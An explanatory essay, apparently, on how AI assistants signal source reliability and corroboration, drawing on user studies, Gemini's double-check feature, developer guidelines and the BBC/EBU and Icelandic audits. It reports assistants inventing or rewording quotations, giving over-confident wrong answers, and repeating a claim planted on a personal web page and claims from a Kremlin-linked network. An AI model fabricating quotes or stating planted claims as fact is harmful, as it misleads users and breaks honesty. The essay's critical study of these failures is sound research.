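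The Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy the most, despite the study's title, followed closely by ChatGPT's assessments, but ChatGPT's assessments had the larger effect on willingness to share. Headlines with reversed labels still seemed more accurate than headlines with no label, much as invalid links increased trust in AI answers. Some people may take the presence of a rating as a sign of quality, whatever the rating is.

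ChatGPT's ratings affected participants' judgments in the expected direction. Participants gave the highest accuracy scores to headlines that ChatGPT called accurate and the lowest to those it called inaccurate. These results don't show that the ratings made participants' beliefs more accurate.

The Ground News labels were less persuasive to conservatives, while ChatGPT's ratings had a more even effect across political groups. An assistant that based its source grades on an outside rating service might therefore persuade some users less than others. But the Ground News labels show political leaning, and people may respond differently to a reliability grade based on how often an outlet has been right.

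The headlines also had randomly assigned numbers of likes, shares and comments, which had no reliable effect on perceived accuracy. This and the finding that five citations did no better than one suggest that people don't treat every large number as corroboration. A count of independent sources might matter more to them, or they might ignore it too.

A source label can also make people less critical of what the source says. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. All the groups judged the same kinds of comments, but the researchers told different groups that a human, an AI or a mixture of the two had written them.

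Authorship labels made little difference to how people rated the sound comments. The fallacious comments scored about 3.4 out of 5 when the label named a human, or a human with AI help. They scored 2.4 to 2.6 when it named an AI, or an AI with human help, or when there was no label. People also spent about three minutes less on the whole task when the label put a human first.

These labels described who wrote a comment, not how reliable the writer was, but a high reliability grade could have a similar effect. A user who sees an A beside the news agency's name might read its story less carefully and miss that it dates the closure to 31 June, which doesn't exist. A separate grade for the information could help the user catch the error if they paid attention to both grades.

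### The test that is missing

No published experiment seems to have shown users of an AI assistant a two-part grade or a count of the independent sources behind an answer. Kelly and colleagues tested Admiralty grades on the public, but without attaching the grades to reports. The experiments with AI answers used confidence marks, links and general statements about agreement, none of which shows whether a second source is independent or just repeats the first.

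A direct test could use two versions of the factory search. In the first, two agencies report the closure independently, and in the second, one agency reports it and two sites reprint the story. Given the agency error rates used earlier, the chance of closure should be 80% in the first version and 50% in the second, even though the second has more pages. Some participants would see ordinary links, some a two-part grade, and some a sentence such as "One agency reports the closure and two sites reprint its story."

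The researchers would need some cases in which the closure was real and some in which it wasn't, to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately. If a label reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, as sources did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, about 300 judgements per format would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The researchers could also record which pages people opened and ask people to explain the label in their own words.

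Finally, the researchers could tell participants that an agency had retracted its story. In the first version, this would leave one report and a 50% chance of closure. In the second, it would leave none, and the chance would return to 20%, because both reprints depend on the retracted story. People who understood the label would lower their estimates to match, while people who had noticed only the number of pages might think two reports were left.

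## What deployed assistants show about sources and certainty

Assistants already mark their answers in ways a user could mistake for corroboration labels. The most common mark is the inline citation, a link or number beside a sentence. Some assistants also list all the pages behind an answer in a panel. In the factory search, a user could open the agency's story and its three reprints from either the citations or the panel, but neither would show that the four pages share an evidence root. A sentence with four links would therefore look better supported than it is.

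ChatGPT also shows a general notice that users should check important facts. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, this notice doesn't depend on what the model answers. So it can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

### Google's double-check button

The feature closest to a corroboration label is the double-check button in Google's Gemini. A user who presses it after reading an answer sees a series of steps, which Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* lists as searching Google, evaluating Gemini's statements and preparing the results. Gemini then colours individual statements. Google explained the colours on a help page in 2024:

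- Green: the search found content that is probably similar to the statement.
- Orange: the search found content that is probably different, or found nothing relevant.
- No colour: there is too little information to evaluate the statement, or it isn't meant as a fact.

Google (2024) made a stronger claim in an announcement to business customers, saying the feature shows which statements are "corroborated or contradicted on the web". The help page doesn't support either word. If Gemini took "the factory has closed" from the agency's story, the search may find that story again, or a reprint, and turn the sentence green. The link beside a green statement doesn't necessarily lead to the page Gemini used, so a user can't easily tell whether the search found a second source or the first one again. Google's explanation also doesn't mention checking how reliable the matching page is.

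Orange is just as ambiguous, because it can mean either that the search found a contradiction or that it found nothing. An analyst would want to separate the two, since a 5 means that a report is improbable and a 6 means that nobody can judge whether it is true. A true statement known only from an obscure register could turn orange, while a popular falsehood could turn green.

These descriptions are more than two years old. Google has replaced the model behind Gemini several times since, and it isn't clear whether the current app still has the button.

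### What developers ask of their models

Under OpenAI's rules, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences. OpenAI ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

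By default, the model should hedge in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "if my sources are correct", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This keeps conversation natural, but the default is questionable because people interpret such phrases so differently.

OpenAI asks for evidence from reliable sources, with citations where appropriate. In one of its examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer gives about 6.97 million and attributes it to the website Worldometer's treatment of United Nations data, which tells the user both the original source and the intermediary. The rejected answer gives 6.11 million from the 2022 census as the current figure. An analyst would probably want to mention both figures, because a 14% gap seems large for a few years' growth.

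OpenAI has revised the rules twice since that version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to base that confidence on evidence even when official bodies take a different view. This resembles the analysts' rule that a report from a reliable source may still be improbable. Anthropic also wants Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. But neither company's rule on uncertainty requires a model to check whether two pages share an origin, or to tell the user how many independent sources it has.

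These rules are also goals, which models may not yet meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. The guessing rates of 50% and more that Artificial Analysis measured for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that neither company has reached its goals yet.

### Whether the cited page supports the answer

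The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

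| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing issue is 18%. The assistants differed much less on accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

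The sourcing question mainly measured whether the cited sources supported the claims in an answer. An answer could also fail by citing nothing or by making false claims about its sources. Some assistants changed or invented quotations, and 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes had significant problems with those quotes. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's bin collectors were on strike, Perplexity gave three quotations, but it had apparently made up two and reworded the third.

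Some answers had several faults at once. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as news and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. It attributed another claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article, so an evaluator could not trace the claim any further.

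The journalists also complained of over-confidence. Gemini's answer to a question from Finland's broadcaster was that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space, and that the questioner might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The audit didn't rate how certain the wording was, so it can't show how often answers were over-confident. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, but that doesn't show whether they hedged the answers they gave.

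The rate of significant issues depended heavily on the kind of question. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. British analysts lower their confidence when a subject is changing quickly, and an assistant could sensibly do the same.

The rates warrant caution. The broadcasters want more control over how assistants use their work, and their journalists were often judging the treatment of their own employer's reports. They also told the assistants to use that employer's content where possible, which may have encouraged false claims about sources. The models are also old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from the product in February 2026.

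The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's part of the audit, 37% of answers had a significant issue, down from 51% in a similar BBC test six months earlier. The samples (237 and 362 answers) are large enough that this drop is probably real, but the drop in answers with significant accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be chance.

None of the criteria measured whether sources were independent. The BBC/EBU toolkit published with the report comes closest, since it lists wrongly attributing syndicated content as an error type.

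### Whether the page deserved citing

A page can fully support a sentence and still be a bad source. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service was about to reopen ahead of an August 2026 referendum on resuming Iceland's accession talks.

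The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate, and Google's Gemini models answered each one twice. One answer drew on about 670 articles that experts wrote for the service between 2011 and 2013. The other drew on a search of the open web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any source they thought unfit.

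The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers, or 35%. They made 110 flags in all, about one for every ten citations, since the average web answer cited nearly six pages. Of these flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and the rest for irrelevant ones. This rate can't be fairly compared with the 6% of answers flagged among those from the curated articles, because the reviewers could flag those articles only for being out of date.

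Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the answers based on curated articles addressed the question, compared with 91.5% for web search. Most of the curated-article answers that didn't address it stated that the articles lacked enough information. That might frustrate users, but it's equivalent to an analyst honestly rating a claim 6, which means its truth can't be judged.

The researchers then compared web answers that had a flagged source with those that didn't:

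| Criterion | With a flagged source | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 90% | 93% |
| Keeps to an appropriate scope | 90% | 95% |
| Free of hallucinations | 84% | 92% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 73% | 83% |
| Sources are relevant | 33% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 47% | 81% |

Answers with flagged sources did a little worse in each of the first four rows, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency and topical fit carry no signal about the sources. That is slightly too strong, because with only 65 flagged answers, the study could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. Still, a user who judged the sources by how well the answer read would have had a weak clue at best.

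The problem here was the choice of source. The most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. The next most common was that an assistant cited a secondary report when the primary source was available, which it could have avoided by tracing the claim to its origin.

Each flag is one person's opinion. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to tell how far they agreed. The flags also can't show whether a label would have helped, because no member of the public saw these answers with or without a label. Einarsson and colleagues call for a study with users to find out.

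Telling the model which sites to trust had little effect. When the researchers removed a list of trusted sites from the instructions in a separate run, the share of citations going to those sites fell from 21% to 12%. Both versions cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, 50 times. Yet the service itself had never cited RÚV in its 287 web answers, although it used the same model and questions and nearly the same instructions. The runs took place a few days apart and collected citations in different formats. If such small changes can affect the choice of sources this much, a developer can't assume that an audit of one version of an assistant applies to the next.

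### Citation errors and planted claims

Einarsson and colleagues also describe several other audits. In 2025 Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested eight AI answer engines and found that citations to news sources were wrong in most of the tests. Onweller and colleagues (2026) found that citations remain imperfect even in frontier systems built for research, though Einarsson and colleagues think such errors are becoming less common as models improve. These errors are in the link between an answer and its source, so grading the source's reliability more accurately wouldn't fix them.

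Planted claims are a different problem, because the assistant may report the page accurately. In 2026 the journalist Thomas Germain put an invented claim on a personal web page, and within a day mainstream assistants were repeating it as fact. The source was poor, and the assistants stated the claim with too much certainty. It would have been accurate to say "one personal website claims this".

The rating company NewsGuard reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of tested responses. The test was about the network's own false claims, so the figure isn't the rate for everyday questions. Alyukov and colleagues later attributed chatbots' citations of such sites less to a general poisoning of the models than to a lack of reliable material on some subjects. An assistant that finds only such pages should probably say that it has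 no good source.

NewsGuard also found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to BBC/EBU. It considers this one reason they repeated more false claims. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found a related fault when it tested models on tens of thousands of questions about public services. The models often failed to indicate gaps in their information. Even perfect source grades would not have solved this, because the problem was how the models expressed certainty.

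### Objections to grading every claim

Grading takes time and computing power. Einarsson and colleagues suggest having a second model vet each cited page, which would add another pass to every question. Users may not want to wait. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time because it had seen that people preferred faster replies. But an assistant could answer first and add the grade afterwards, as Gemini's double-check did. It could also store its assessments of pages. The 1,088 citations in the reviewed Icelandic web answers pointed to only 442 different pages, so vetting each page once would have cut the number of checks by about 60%. Corroboration is harder to store because it has to be worked out for each claim.

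A stronger objection to grading every claim is that it would clutter the answer. An answer with ten factual sentences would need ten grades, most of them on things the user doesn't doubt. Developers are moving toward fewer qualifications, and OpenAI advertised its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant partly as a reduction in unnecessary caveats. The sensible response is to grade fewer claims. OpenAI's own test is whether the uncertainty would change what the user does. Under that test, an assistant would grade the claim that the factory has closed if the user was about to drive there, but not the year it opened. Users might take an unmarked claim for a verified one, so the assistant would have to explain what a missing label means.

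Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list of outlets gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body and arguably for an AI company too. They suggest having independent experts label sources, or letting users choose which sites an assistant may search. An assistant can also avoid much of the dispute over who rates outlets by describing where a story came from. For example, without judging a news agency, it can say that three sites reprint the agency's story. But even an assistant that shows no grades has to choose which pages to cite. The Icelandic service passed over the country's main broadcaster 287 times, though no one had decided that it should.

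Where an assistant does rate outlets, a single grade for a whole site may be too coarse. The reviewers flagged eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site. All those flagged as untrustworthy were opinion pieces by members of the public. A single grade for Vísir would have rated its reporting too low or its opinion pieces too high.

Political bias is a harder objection to answer. The Icelandic reviewers flagged both of the cited outlets whose readers lean nationalist, and the researchers accept that people might see their reviewers as pro-EU. They point out that the public also rates the heavily flagged outlets as less independent, but a national survey can be biased too, and an independent outlet can still be inaccurate. The best defence would be to base grades on how often an outlet's checkable reports have proved true, publish the evidence, and test whether the grades are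 equally accurate for outlets on the left and right. Equal average grades would be the wrong target if the outlets' records differ. Leaving out grades doesn't make an assistant neutral either. In the earlier run, 57% of the service's citations to Icelandic news outlets covered by a national media survey went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, while in the later run the citations matched the population.

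Finally, publishers would try to game the grades. If an assistant rewarded pages for having references, statistics or a named author, publishers would add them, and language models make all three easy to produce. A record of accurate reports is harder to fake because it takes time to build and the reports have to hold up when checked. A site with no record would get an F, however professional it looked, and a network of new sites would add little even if the assistant failed to notice that one group ran them all. However, honest newcomers would also start with an F. A patient publisher could also build a good record and then exploit it, so the assistant would have to keep reviewing its grades, as the UK Ministry of Defence tells its staff to do.
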